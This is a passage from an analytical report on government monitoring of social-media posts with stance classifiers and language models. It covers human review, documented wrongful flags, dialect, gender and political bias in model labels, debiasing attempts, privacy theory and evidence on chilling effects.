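| 20% | 79,200 | 9% |
| 90% | 9,900 | 43% |
| 99% | 990 | 88% |

Human review makes the list far more accurate if reviewers reject 99% of the wrong flags, though 990 wrong ones remain. It hardly helps if they accept most of the software's decisions. Checking 107,000 posts at 30 seconds each would take one person about 22 working weeks, so reviewers are under pressure to accept them.

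In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested how far people follow a model's suggestions. They hired 410 people online to mark the themes in extracts from recorded conversations, mainly 200 extracts in which New Yorkers talked about Covid-19 and vaccines. Five people worked on each extract. Some worked unaided, and others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested. A majority of the five chose only 40% of GPT-4's themes when they worked unaided, but 81% to 87% when they could see its suggestions, whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI. The people with suggestions were no faster, but they were more confident.

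Some of the extra agreement may be legitimate, since a suggestion can remind people of a theme they overlooked. But the suggestions also changed the findings. The majority marked "basing decisions on data" as a reason for getting vaccinated in 4 extracts when unaided and in 19 with GPT-4's help. The model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against labels that people had chosen after seeing its suggestions. An agency that measures accuracy by how often its reviewers confirm flags would also be grading the model against judgments it had influenced.

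The experiment involved paid online workers and themes rather than stances, and Schroeder and colleagues say that experts might be less suggestible. A trained intelligence analyst might resist a bad flag, or might be more likely to accept it because missing a real threat would do far more harm than getting a theme wrong.

A reviewer also has to be able to tell which label is right. Trained readers sometimes agree very closely. *A Context-Aware Dataset for Stance Detection in Bioethical Controversies on Reddit* (2026), which includes the surrounding conversation, reports 95% agreement on posts about human clinical trials. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two annotators gave the same stance label to 86% of 150 sentences about the war in Ukraine (a kappa of 0.77). A language model agreed less with each of them (kappas of 0.62 and 0.58), so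 a human check would probably have helped in this case.

Agreement was much lower on the 40 statements in *Beyond Polarization*, where four graduate students scored 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa adjusts for chance. The researchers compared each student's label, and then the model's, with the consensus of the other three students. The model was at least as close to the consensus as the student in 150 of 160 comparisons. *Beyond Polarization* presents this as support for using the model in bulk, and recommends combining many statements to get stable figures for groups. The result is less reassuring for individuals, because it suggests that a single human reviewer would be about as reliable as the model on such statements.

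Joseph and colleagues' results help explain why these figures vary so much. Their annotators recorded how confident they were, and were supposed to choose "very confident" only when a tweet stated its stance outright. When both annotators were very confident, they agreed on almost every tweet. When only one was, alpha was between 0.7 and 0.9. When neither was, it fell sharply, to the 0.40 already mentioned for lockdowns. Tweets on which both were very confident made up 72% of the sample on masks but only 39% on lockdowns. Human review therefore works best on explicit posts, which software also classifies best, and adds least on indirect ones.

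The share of flags that reviewers reject is a simple test of whether review is working. In the million-post example, careful reviewers would reject more than nine flags in ten. If an agency's reviewers confirm most flags, its software is much more accurate than in the example, the stance it is looking for is much more common, or the reviewers are not really checking.

### Wrong about the text, the person or the danger

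A reviewer who never misread a post would still remove only some of the mistakes, because a flag can be wrong in three separate ways.

| Mistake | Example | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The label misstates the text | A nurse quotes a vaccine rumour to rebut it, and the software labels her post anti-vaccine | A careful reader with the whole thread |
| The label fits the text but not the person | A man shares his sister's petition against a mandate he supports | His own account of what he thinks |
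| The label is right, but an official treats the stance as a threat | A woman writes that she will fight the mandate in court, and an officer opens a file on her | A rule about what officers may act on |

Joseph and colleagues found mismatches between their labels and people's survey answers on Trump as well as on vaccines and masks. Excluding neutral answers, about 25% of the people they labelled anti-Trump had given a pro-Trump answer in the survey. Reweighting to the survey's proportions would lower this to about 15%. Timing may again explain part of the mismatch, and annotators may have misread some posts. The instructions also let annotators infer a stance on vaccines from a post about masks, because the two views usually go together. That assumption is reasonable for a population but wrong for anyone who holds an unusual combination of views.

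Treating a lawful opinion as a threat is a mistake even when the classifier has identified the opinion correctly. Publishing better error rates would not help the woman in the table, and a perfect classifier would make this mistake more common because it would find more of the people who hold the opinion.

### Two misread posts

There is no publicly documented case in which harm to a person was traced to an automated stance label. The two closest cases involved a different kind of software.

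In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian worker over a Facebook post. According to Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, he had written "good morning" in Arabic, and the officers relied on an automatic translation that read "hurt them". *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (Arab News, 2017) reports that the police confirmed they had mistakenly arrested and then released a man suspected of incitement, but would neither confirm nor deny the fuller account, which came from the newspaper Haaretz. If that account is right, the error came from translation software, so an officer could have interpreted the translated words correctly and still arrested the wrong man.

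The second case is much better documented, thanks to Walker's *Investigation Report* (2016). The Oregon Department of Justice hired Carolyn Walker, a lawyer, to investigate its own staff. In September 2015 the department's intelligence unit was trying out Digital Stakeout, a program that searches public posts by keyword and place. An agent searched for #blacklivesmatter together with a hashtag insulting the police, and limited the results to Salem. The search turned up tweets by Erious Johnson, the department's director of civil rights.

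One tweet showed the logo of the hip-hop group Public Enemy, a silhouette in the crosshairs of a gun, captioned with a warning. The silhouette represents a Black man as the target, but the agent was sure it was a police officer because of the hat. None of the tweets attached to his memo contained the insult he had searched for.

Several people had the chance to stop it. An analyst told Walker that five people, including the unit's legal adviser, looked at the posts on the agent's screen and that nobody objected to the search. The chief counsel and the deputy attorney general approved a written report after hearing a description of the image but not seeing it. A week later the chief counsel read a fuller description, recognised the logo and told a colleague so. He still passed the report to the deputy attorney general, who gave it to the attorney general, Ellen Rosenblum. The chief counsel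 told Walker that seeing the memo had greatly reduced his worry about a threat, but he was still concerned that negative posts about the police could reflect badly on Rosenblum.

The case began with a misread image. After someone corrected the misreading, it continued as a concern about opinions. Walker found that people believed the posts were threatening partly because no one with a different point of view was involved. She also found that the search broke federal and state rules.

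Johnson sued the state and received $205,000 in a settlement. He left his job and agreed not to apply for another state post for five years (Jaquiss, 2017, *Erious Johnson, Jr. and Nkenge Harmon Johnson Agree to Settle Lawsuits*). The defendants admitted no fault (Associated Press, 2017). Rosenblum apologised publicly and fired the agent, but an arbitrator later reinstated him (Dorn, 2017, *Johnson Says Oregon DOJ Didn't Show 'Loyalty' In Civil Rights Case*).

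Digital Stakeout found the tweets and people misread them, so the case is evidence about human review, not classifiers. It became known because the attorney general told Johnson about the report. The lack of cases involving stance classifiers is weak evidence that they do no harm, since people rarely learn that an agency has flagged them, and the agency may be unable to reconstruct how it found them. The trial version of Digital Stakeout kept no record of searches, so Walker had to rely on the search terms that employees said they had used.

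## Bias by dialect, writing style, gender and political side

The agent in Salem mistook an image from hip-hop for a threat to the police. Software can also misclassify some groups more often than others, and a single accuracy figure for everyone does not show the difference. A classifier is biased if its error rates differ between groups, such as speakers of two dialects or supporters of two parties.

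Suppose two groups each write 1,000 posts about a policy, and 200 posts in each group oppose it. A classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 for both groups, but its specificity is 0.9 for group A and 0.8 for group B, perhaps because it misclassifies some of group B's slang as hostility.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that oppose the policy | 200 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 160 |
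| Share of posts flagged | 24% | 32% |
| Precision | 67% | 50% |

The groups hold the same opinions, but the classifier is twice as likely to flag a harmless post from group B as one from group A. Correcting the totals may not remove this bias. An analyst who hand-labelled posts from both groups together would measure a specificity of 0.85, and the usual correction would then put opposition at 14% in group A and 26% in group B. The overall estimate would be correct at 20%, which is also the true figure for each group.

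Researchers often measure such gaps with the equal-opportunity difference:

EO = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, group B) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, group A)

Here y is a post's true label, ŷ is the classifier's label, and 1 stands for whichever label the researcher is checking. EO ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no gap. If 1 stands for "opposes", the formula compares the two sensitivities and gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. If 1 stands for "does not oppose", it compares the specificities and gives 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. A researcher who did only the first calculation would conclude that this classifier is fair.

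### Dialect and writing style

*Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to five language models. It used three sets of stance-labelled posts: the P-Stance tweets about Trump, Biden and Sanders; a second set of tweets about Trump and Biden; and posts from a debating website about abortion, gay rights, marijuana and Barack Obama.

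The collections don't include information about who wrote the posts, so the researchers had a program guess the dialect of each P-Stance tweet. It labelled 339 as African American English, a variety with its own grammar, and 20,575 as Standard American English. They compared the 339 with 1,000 random samples of the same size from the standard tweets, with as many tweets for each politician as against. For writing style, they sorted posts into four levels from easy to very difficult using a readability formula, 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word). The table gives the average size of the gaps, regardless of direction.

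| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 7B | FLAN-T5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Text complexity | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

In their abstract, Dubreuil and colleagues present as a main finding that the models tend to associate African American dialect with opposition to Trump. But in their results section, they report "very little bias" from dialect. Only FLAN-T5 showed this association, and the effect was small.

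Chance could explain much of what remains. The 339 tweets divide into six combinations of politician and stance, averaging about 57 tweets each. If a perfectly fair model labelled 80% of such tweets correctly, chance alone would produce gaps averaging about 0.04. The study is therefore weak evidence of a dialect bias, but it is too small to rule out a modest one. All five models are old by 2026 standards, so the figures are a poor guide to the systems an agency would buy now.

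Another difficulty is that the two sets of tweets differ in more than dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by pairing tweets that express the same thing in standard and African American English. Models rated each pair on 12 traits, and their ratings showed dialect bias. This is stronger evidence that models react to dialect itself, but the study tested traits a reader might attribute to the writer, not stance.

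The results for writing style are more striking. Four of the five models showed some tendency to treat complicated prose as opposition to marijuana and simple prose as support, though the tendency was weaker in Falcon. Mistral's gap reached −0.4, meaning it was far less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in simply written posts. GPT-3.5 and Llama tended to read difficult texts as opposing gay rights. The models showed little such bias on abortion. Some of the gaps are based on few posts, since only about 180 posts opposed marijuana and these were spread over four reading levels.

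A model biased by writing style could also be biased by class, because readability on social media correlates with socio-economic status, according to a study that Dubreuil and colleagues cite. A council that used such a model to gauge opinion on a drugs policy might hear the objections of better-educated residents and miss the same objections written in plainer words.

### Gender and language

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) covers 219 systems for scoring the tone of text, submitted by 50 teams. Given matching sentences about women and men, between 75% and 86% of the systems consistently scored one gender's sentences higher.

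A 2024 study by Yingjie Li and Yue Zhang also found gender bias in stance labels. According to Dubreuil and colleagues, it tested BERT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sentences generated from templates. Templates isolate the effect of gender because the rest of the sentence can stay the same. But people don't write in templates, so the gap on real posts may be much larger or smaller.

The best evidence on real comments and newer models is in Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS*. They collected 9,600 comments from popular YouTube channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three annotators from the channel's country labelled each comment as negative, positive or neutral about gender, or as not about gender. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.77 on negative comments but only 0.50 on positive ones. Models most often misclassified supportive comments as negative, because people who condemn violence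 against women use many of the same words as people who are hostile to women. A count based on such labels would overstate hostility, and a list of hostile accounts would include people who campaign against that hostility.

Every model did best on English. GPT-5-nano, a cheap model that a large operation might choose, scored 0.62 for stance on English comments and 0.36 on comments in languages other than each country's main ones. Koch and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because software identified the languages and the smallest group had few comments.

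The human labels also varied in quality. Annotators' agreement on stance, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.49 in Nigeria. Annotators disagreed partly over expressions such as *nwanyi oma*, Igbo for "good woman", which can be a description, a compliment or a stereotype. Tests of bias compare the software's labels with the annotators' labels, so if the annotators misread a dialect and the software learns to make the same mistake, the test will show no bias.

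What counts as "neither" may differ between languages. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the variation in what counted as neutral as the choice of model did. The study tested writing, so the result may not apply to labelling. If it does, an agency comparing opinion across language communities would be applying a different standard to each.

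### Political side

In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers had two OpenAI models and two Llama models label 200 manifesto statements on immigration, first without a party name and then with the name of each of four Austrian parties. Adding the name of the left-wing Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 points more likely, and adding that of the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. These estimates are more cautious than the 46 points given earlier. The names of the two centrist parties also shifted the models' labels, but the human coders reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party.

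A writer's party can be real evidence of what a statement means. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could mean almost anything, and a careful reader would take into account that a Green wrote it. But using party as a cue assumes that people hold their party's usual view, so it fails for dissenters, who may be the people an analyst of party opinion wants to find. It also gives the same words different labels depending on who wrote them, which is hard to defend when the label goes into someone's file.

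Models also judge the same sentence differently depending on which politician it names. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news reports and had seven models judge the sentiment towards the person named. The sentences were chosen so that changing the name should not change the answer, but it changed the answers of every model in all six languages tested. On average, the models gave more negative labels to politicians on the right and far right, and more positive ones to those on the left, centre-left and centre. The gaps were wider in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and wider in the large versions of Llama and Qwen than in the small ones.

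This test measured sentiment towards a target, which is close to stance. If the same bias appears in stance classification, a list of a right-wing politician's critics would include more people who had only shared a news report, and a list of a left-wing politician's critics would miss more of the real critics.

Software can also undercount one side of an issue. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, ran three small open models on 280 of the 2016 tweets about legalising abortion, 67.5% of which are against it. Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labelled 43.9% as against, and Zephyr labelled 27.9%, so Mistral and Qwen must have missed at least 35% of the opposing tweets, and Zephyr at least 59%. Kotte calls this neutrality bias, because the models labelled tweets with a clear stance as "none". A model that undercounts one side is not necessarily biased against it, since it could miss the other side's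 tweets at the same rate. But when two thirds of the tweets are on one side, even an equal rate of misses would make opinion look more evenly divided than it is.

### A model's opinions and its mistakes

Much research on political bias in language models examines the opinions that models express. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), for example, compared models' predicted votes with real votes in parliament and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies in the models. A model with such leanings could still label posts correctly, just as an annotator who votes Green can tell that a post attacks the Greens.

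*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent test of such opinions. Its benchmark has 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries, with 100 from the ruling bloc and 100 from the opposition in each country. A model has to identify the position in a post and then give its own, in answer to seven prompts. Of the 100 posts from Russia's ruling bloc, GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, consistently supported 4 and opposed 17. Of the 100 from the Russian opposition, it consistently supported 42 and opposed 2. In the United States, most models favoured posts by Democrats over posts by Republicans.

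These answers are not labelling errors, since a model that opposes a post defending the invasion of Ukraine has presumably understood it. The models' opinions are also less stable than a single questionnaire would suggest. Osman and colleagues compared three ways of asking Gemma 3 12B for its view on 1,460 cases where its multiple-choice answers were already consistent, and all three gave the same view in only 49% of them.

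In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether political opinions cause labelling errors by instructing Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to answer as someone from a given part of the political spectrum, such as the authoritarian right. This had a modest effect on the models' hate-speech labels, smaller than the effect of model size or of which group the posts were about. The result suggests that a model's politics are a minor source of error for that task, although playing a role is not the same as having a built-in leaning.

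Current models seldom mistake support for opposition, as the test of GPT-5.6 on Chinese conversations showed, so a model's political bias can rarely reverse the stance it assigns to a post. Bias could still affect which ambiguous posts the model labels as supporting or opposing, and a measure that combined all errors would not show this.

Labels can vary a great deal depending on the model. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) used three models to classify BBC and Guardian articles about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as left, right or centre. DeepSeek-V3 consistently leaned towards "left", while Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of BERT stayed nearer the centre. The prompt for DeepSeek and Gemini did not define the three labels, so each relied on its own interpretation, and some of the apparent political bias may come from the vague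 prompt.

Information about a text's author can also sway a model. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements. The models largely agreed with one another when they saw no source, but all four gave lower agreement scores to statements that the researchers attributed to Chinese people. This study also tested how models evaluate claims rather than how they classify stance, but its result is a good reason to keep names and nationalities out of a classifier's prompt.

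### Equal error rates and equal precision

Dubreuil and colleagues also use predictive parity, which compares precision between groups. When a stance is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect classifier generally can't have both equal error rates and equal precision across the groups, though each seems a reasonable goal.

A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 might be applied to 1,000 posts from each of two towns. In Easton, 200 posts oppose a policy, so precision is 67%, as for group A. In Weston, 500 posts oppose it, and the classifier makes 400 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 89%. A flag on a post from Easton is therefore three times as likely to be wrong, even though the classifier's error rates are the same in both towns.

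The general reason is easiest to see by counting correct flags per wrong flag:

precision / (1 − precision) = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × [base rate / (1 − base rate)]

The error rates are equal, so the first bracket is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 for both towns. The second bracket depends only on how common the stance is, and is 0.25 in Easton and 1 in Weston. Multiplying the brackets gives two correct flags per wrong one in Easton and eight in Weston. These ratios can be equal only if the stance is equally common in both towns, or in special cases such as a classifier that never makes a wrong flag.

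An operator could equalize precision by changing the error rates. Lowering Weston's specificity to 0.6 would cut its precision to 67%, but it would also quadruple the wrong flags there. Raising Easton's specificity to 0.975 would raise its precision to 89%, which is better for everyone but requires a much better classifier, or one that catches fewer opponents. Dubreuil and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each group the same mixture of stances, but real posts aren't balanced this way.

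The same arithmetic applies to political labels. *Read Between the Lines* (Lia, Dipta and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 200 Bangla news articles, of which 95 criticised the government, 33 leaned towards it and 72 were neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 73% of the critical articles and 70% of the supportive ones. When it labelled an article critical it was right 90% of the time, but when it labelled one supportive it was right only 52% of the time. If it had wrongly labelled articles supportive at the same rate as it wrongly labelled them critical, the 52% would have been about 65%. Most of the gap therefore comes from how few articles were supportive. The rest comes from labelling too many articles supportive, a tendency Lia and colleagues saw in many models.

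Which measure should take priority depends on who the errors affect. Specificity matters to someone who doesn't hold the stance, because it determines their chance of being wrongly listed. An official deciding how far to trust a flag needs to know the classifier's precision, which may differ between communities.

### What debiasing has achieved

The easiest remedy is to reword the prompt. Kotte tried three alternatives to a plain instruction, and the table shows the percentage of abortion tweets that each model then labelled "against". The true figure was 67.5%.

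| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Added language about safety and fairness | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| "You are a labelling function", in effect | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Brief reasoning before the answer | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 |

Reasoning helped Mistral considerably and made Qwen worse. Mentioning fairness made two of the three models less accurate. The models are small, and a stronger one might respond better to instructions.

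Checking only the total can hide the problem. In a set of tweets of which 43.0% were hate speech, Zephyr also labeled 43.0% as hate speech. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others, and the two errors happened to cancel out.

Hiding names works better. Elbouanani and colleagues replaced politicians' names with invented ones that matched their gender, age and country. This made the models more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate, though some inconsistency remained. The method is easy to apply to posts about a politician, but it can't remove the clues in the writer's dialect or style.

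Other researchers retrain the software. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) proposes a second network that corrects a language model's labels for two biases, one from the tone of a text and one from the model's attitude to the target. It finds that more biased results were usually also less accurate, so reducing these biases need not lower accuracy. The paper does not address bias related to who wrote the text. For dialect, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* recommends training a model to give both tweets in a pair identical scores. This targets the bias directly, but the model could still misread slang that the pairs do not contain.

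The evidence is clearest for training on local data. Koch and colleagues trained a small classifier on labelled comments from all three countries and got an average F1 of 0.67 for stance, against 0.64 for GPT-5.4. When they trained it on two countries and tested it on the third, it scored 0.47. On the random sample of comments, which is closest to what a live system would see, the classifier trained on all three countries scored 0.64 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.53. So a government that wants similar accuracy across communities probably has to pay people from each of them to label posts.

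An operator could also set a stricter threshold for the group that gets more wrong flags. In the first example, this could raise group B's specificity from 0.8 to 0.9, but the software would miss more of the opponents in that group. The operator would also need to identify each author's group, which people rarely state in their posts. Guessing authors' race or dialect to treat them fairly would add another sensitive label to their files.

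To measure the gap, an auditor has to seek out many posts from each group. About 1.6% of the P-Stance tweets that Dubreuil and colleagues used were in African American English, so a random sample of 500 would contain about eight. With 100 harmless posts from each group, a measured gap of 0.1 in specificity would be compatible with a true gap of anywhere from almost zero to 0.2. With 1,000 from each, the range would narrow to between 0.07 and 0.13.

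### Whether fixing bias is enough

The case for monitoring depends partly on bias being fixable. People judging opinions are biased too, as the Austrian coders were, but an agency can run a classifier through 10,000 test posts, which it can't do with an officer. It can then publish the error rates for each group and reject the classifier if it fails. If the agency is going to look for threats anyway, using a tested classifier may well be fairer to minorities than relying on an officer's hunches, and refusing to improve it would leave the people it misreads worse off.

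The argument for equal accuracy across groups is a good one where the harm comes from errors. If a health agency counts doubts about a vaccine to decide where to send nurses, and its classifier misreads one community, the agency sends them to the wrong place. Making the classifier equally accurate for everyone removes most of that harm.

The argument is much weaker when the output is a list of named people. The equal-opportunity formula treats the label as a benefit, such as a loan or a job offer, so Dubreuil and colleagues describe a group as discriminated against when the software is less likely to give its members a label they deserve. With a list of government critics, the group that the software misses more often is better off. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of opposing posts in standard English and 60% of those in a minority dialect. Raising the second rate to 80% would satisfy the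 formula, but it would flag another 20 of every 100 opposing posts in the dialect and put more of the minority's lawful critics on the list.

Error rates also do not depend on why an agency chose a target. A system that looked only for posts supporting Palestinians could be equally accurate for every dialect, gender and nationality and still examine only one side of an argument. Testing the classifier would not reveal this, because the agency chose the target before the classifier ran.

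Someone who accepts all this could still support monitoring, arguing that a list of critics does no harm if nobody misuses it. The disagreement then shifts from bias to whether a government may keep such a list at all, however accurate, and whether people who know about it will still speak freely.

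## Public posts, privacy and the chilling effect

The simplest defence of keeping a list of critics is that everything on it came from public posts. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The post is public.
2. Anyone may read what is public.
3. Software does what a reader does, only faster.
4. So labelling the post wrongs nobody.

There are good arguments for letting government agencies search public posts. Someone who pins a notice to a lamp post can't complain when a police officer reads it. Newspapers, companies and campaign groups all search posts for mentions of themselves, and it would be odd to forbid only the bodies whose job includes preventing attacks. People do announce violence in public, and if an agency ignored a threat that anyone could have read, the victims would have a serious complaint. There are also too many posts for people to read them all. At 30 seconds a post, a million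 posts would take one person about four years of full-time work. Software may also intrude less than a human reader, since no person sees the posts it doesn't flag.

The US government gives a similar security reason. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which answers the unions' lawsuit over Catch and Revoke, cites two orders by President Trump. One aims to protect citizens from foreigners who plan terrorist attacks, and the other responds to antisemitic vandalism and violence.

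### Testing the premises

Some posts are public only because their authors had little choice. In June 2025 the State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to set their profiles to "public". A May 2025 cable about applicants linked to Harvard had told consular officers to consider whether having a private account, or none, affected an applicant's credibility. In a UAW survey, 27 members said they had made a private account public because of the monitoring, and 22 of them believed they might otherwise face action by the government.

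Someone who posts under a pseudonym makes their words public but not their identity. According to the unions, applicants for immigration benefits must now list every account name they have used in the past five years, which allows the government to link them to their pseudonymous posts.

Anyone may generally read a public post, but that doesn't mean they may use it however they like. In many countries, an employer may learn from a public post that a job applicant is pregnant but may not reject her for it. It also matters who is reading, because a government may be able to cancel a student's visa over a post, while a neighbour can't.

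The claim that software only speeds up reading is the weakest of the three, because speed changes whose posts an agency can afford to read. Paying someone $20 an hour to read a million posts would cost about $167,000, while a language model would cost $1,300 or less at the prices Li and colleagues paid. An agency that once had to concentrate on people it already suspected can now check everyone who mentions it. *Stop the Chill* (2026), an article by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to restrict these tools, compares this to a dragnet that flags viewpoints instead of actions. It also points out that the targets vary. In 2021 a unit of the US Postal Service used AI tools to follow posts about protests against lockdowns and 5G on Parler and Telegram, where many of the accounts leaned to the right.

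Software also compiles separate comments by the same person. Lee and colleagues found that pooling a person's comments from non-political forums helps a model guess their party. A comment about a diet or a church may reveal almost nothing by itself, and the person may never have mentioned a party. By posting the comments, they agreed at most to let people read them. The inferred party is new information that they did not publish, and if it is wrong, it attributes to them an opinion they have never held.

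People often guess each other's politics, and a neighbour who guesses wrong has hardly invaded anyone's privacy. Inferring someone's politics seems objectionable mainly when somebody records the guess and passes it to an official who can act on it, and who may treat it as something the person said.

### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum, explains how people can keep a privacy interest in something they have published. She set it out in a 2004 article and in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her account, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the setting it came from, and secrecy is only one special case. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to share it with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Nissenbaum describes each movement of information by its subject,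 its sender, its recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. Changing one of these can break the norms of the original setting even if nobody learns a secret.

The case of Rümeysa Öztürk shows how this applies to entirely public writing. In March 2024 Öztürk, a graduate student at Tufts University, and three co-authors published an opinion piece in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to student government resolutions about Israel and Palestine. Analysts in ICE's investigative branch later included the piece in a report on her.

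| | In the student newspaper | In the government's report |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | The university | Öztürk |
| Sender | Four authors | ICE analysts |
| Recipient | People interested in Tufts | State Department officials |
| Kind of information | An argument about university policy | Evidence of a foreign student's views |
| Terms | Published for debate | Passed on as possible grounds for cancelling a visa |

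The State Department cancelled her visa, and agents arrested her in March 2025. A department official had noted that DHS had supplied no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or made public statements supporting a terrorist organisation. DHS said its investigations had found "activities in support of Hamas". According to the unions, an immigration judge later decided that DHS had no legal grounds to deport her.

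Changing norms pose a difficulty for the theory. If everyone came to expect governments to search their posts, the searches might seem to fit the setting, and an agency could make its monitoring acceptable just by announcing it. Nissenbaum answers that a practice which breaks established norms is justified only if it serves the purposes of the setting, and wider values such as freedom and fairness, better than the old norms did. A student newspaper exists partly so that students can argue about their university, and they will probably argue less if they expect immigration analysts to read it. The same test easily justifies reporting an explicit threat to the police, since a threat contributes nothing to the debate and most people already expect readers to report one.

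### One post, a poll and a permanent file

The argument that police may read public posts because anyone can works well when an officer reads "Force this on my kids and I'll burn your office down" and investigates. The officer is acting on the words of the post and doesn't need to infer the writer's politics. If the post had been "We will fight this mandate in every court in the country", the officer could have taken no action and the writer would have lost nothing.

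A polling firm that classifies 100,000 posts about the mandate relies much more on speed and inference. This is still fairly easy to defend if the firm publishes totals and deletes the rest, because it is combining posts to learn about a population and keeps nothing about any one person. Unlike a conventional poll, though, it doesn't let people refuse to take part.

If a government kept a permanent file on every critic, all three premises could be true of each post and the conclusion would still be hard to accept. The premises describe a single act of reading. A file combines posts from different years and settings with added inferences, and it remains available to later officials who may want it for other purposes. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of John Catt even though the 66 entries about him mostly recorded things that police officers had seen him do in public.

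A file of critics is a poor place to start looking for people who are becoming violent, though earlier posts could help an investigator who already has a threat to assess. If one critic in 10,000 were dangerous, a file on a million critics would contain 100 dangerous people and 999,900 others. The stance label couldn't separate them because they would all have the same one. The Brennan Center's *Social Media* (2019) says there is little evidence that monitoring social media is an effective way to find people who pose safety risks. The centre campaigns against such programmes, and agencies may have successes they don't publish, but it would be up to the agencies to show that recording opinions, as well as threats, helped to prevent violence.

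One of the orders that the government cites includes both those who plan attacks and those who "espouse hateful ideology" in its list of foreigners to guard against.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

A file can also affect people who are not in it. A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or association because they fear being watched or punished. Deterring people from posting threats is a benefit of monitoring rather than a chilling effect. To show a chilling effect, a researcher needs evidence that people said less, that what they held back was lawful, and that fear of monitoring was the reason. None of the main studies shows all three, and none tested a stance classifier.

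The best-known evidence on what people actually did concerns reading. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million views in all. The articles matched terms that DHS listed under "terrorism" for its own monitoring of social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Penney then fitted this model:

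views in month t = b₀ + b₁ × t + b₂ × after + b₃ × months since June 2013 + error

Here b₀ is the starting level and b₁ is the monthly growth before the leaks. "After" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 afterwards, so b₂ measures a sudden jump or drop, and b₃ measures any change in the rate of growth.

| Articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Over 30% |
| The same, without "Hamas" | Just under 25% |
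| The 30 that raised most privacy concern | 26% |
| Articles on domestic security, such as government agencies | 19%, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Penney left out the "Hamas" article because its readership had soared during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. The 15% drop across English Wikipedia matters more, because it includes articles few people would be afraid to read, such as those about *Game of Thrones*. Subtracting it from the drop for the terrorism articles leaves a possible chilling effect of 10 or 11 percentage points. The articles on domestic security may be a better comparison because their subject is similar but unlikely to worry readers. They fell by 19%, or by 7% after correcting for the similarity between one month's views and the next. With the same correction, the terrorism articles fell by 25%. The gap between the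 two groups is therefore about 7 to 18 points, depending on the method.

*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in the Signpost, the newsletter written by Wikipedia's editors, praises Penney's care but notes that the article view counts cover only desktop computers. Readers were moving to phones at the time, which might explain part of the slow decline Penney found after June 2013, when growth of about 41,000 views a month turned into a loss of about 26,000. The move to phones is much less likely to explain a sudden drop.

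Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This is below the midpoint and fits a moderate effect among the more cautious readers better than widespread avoidance.

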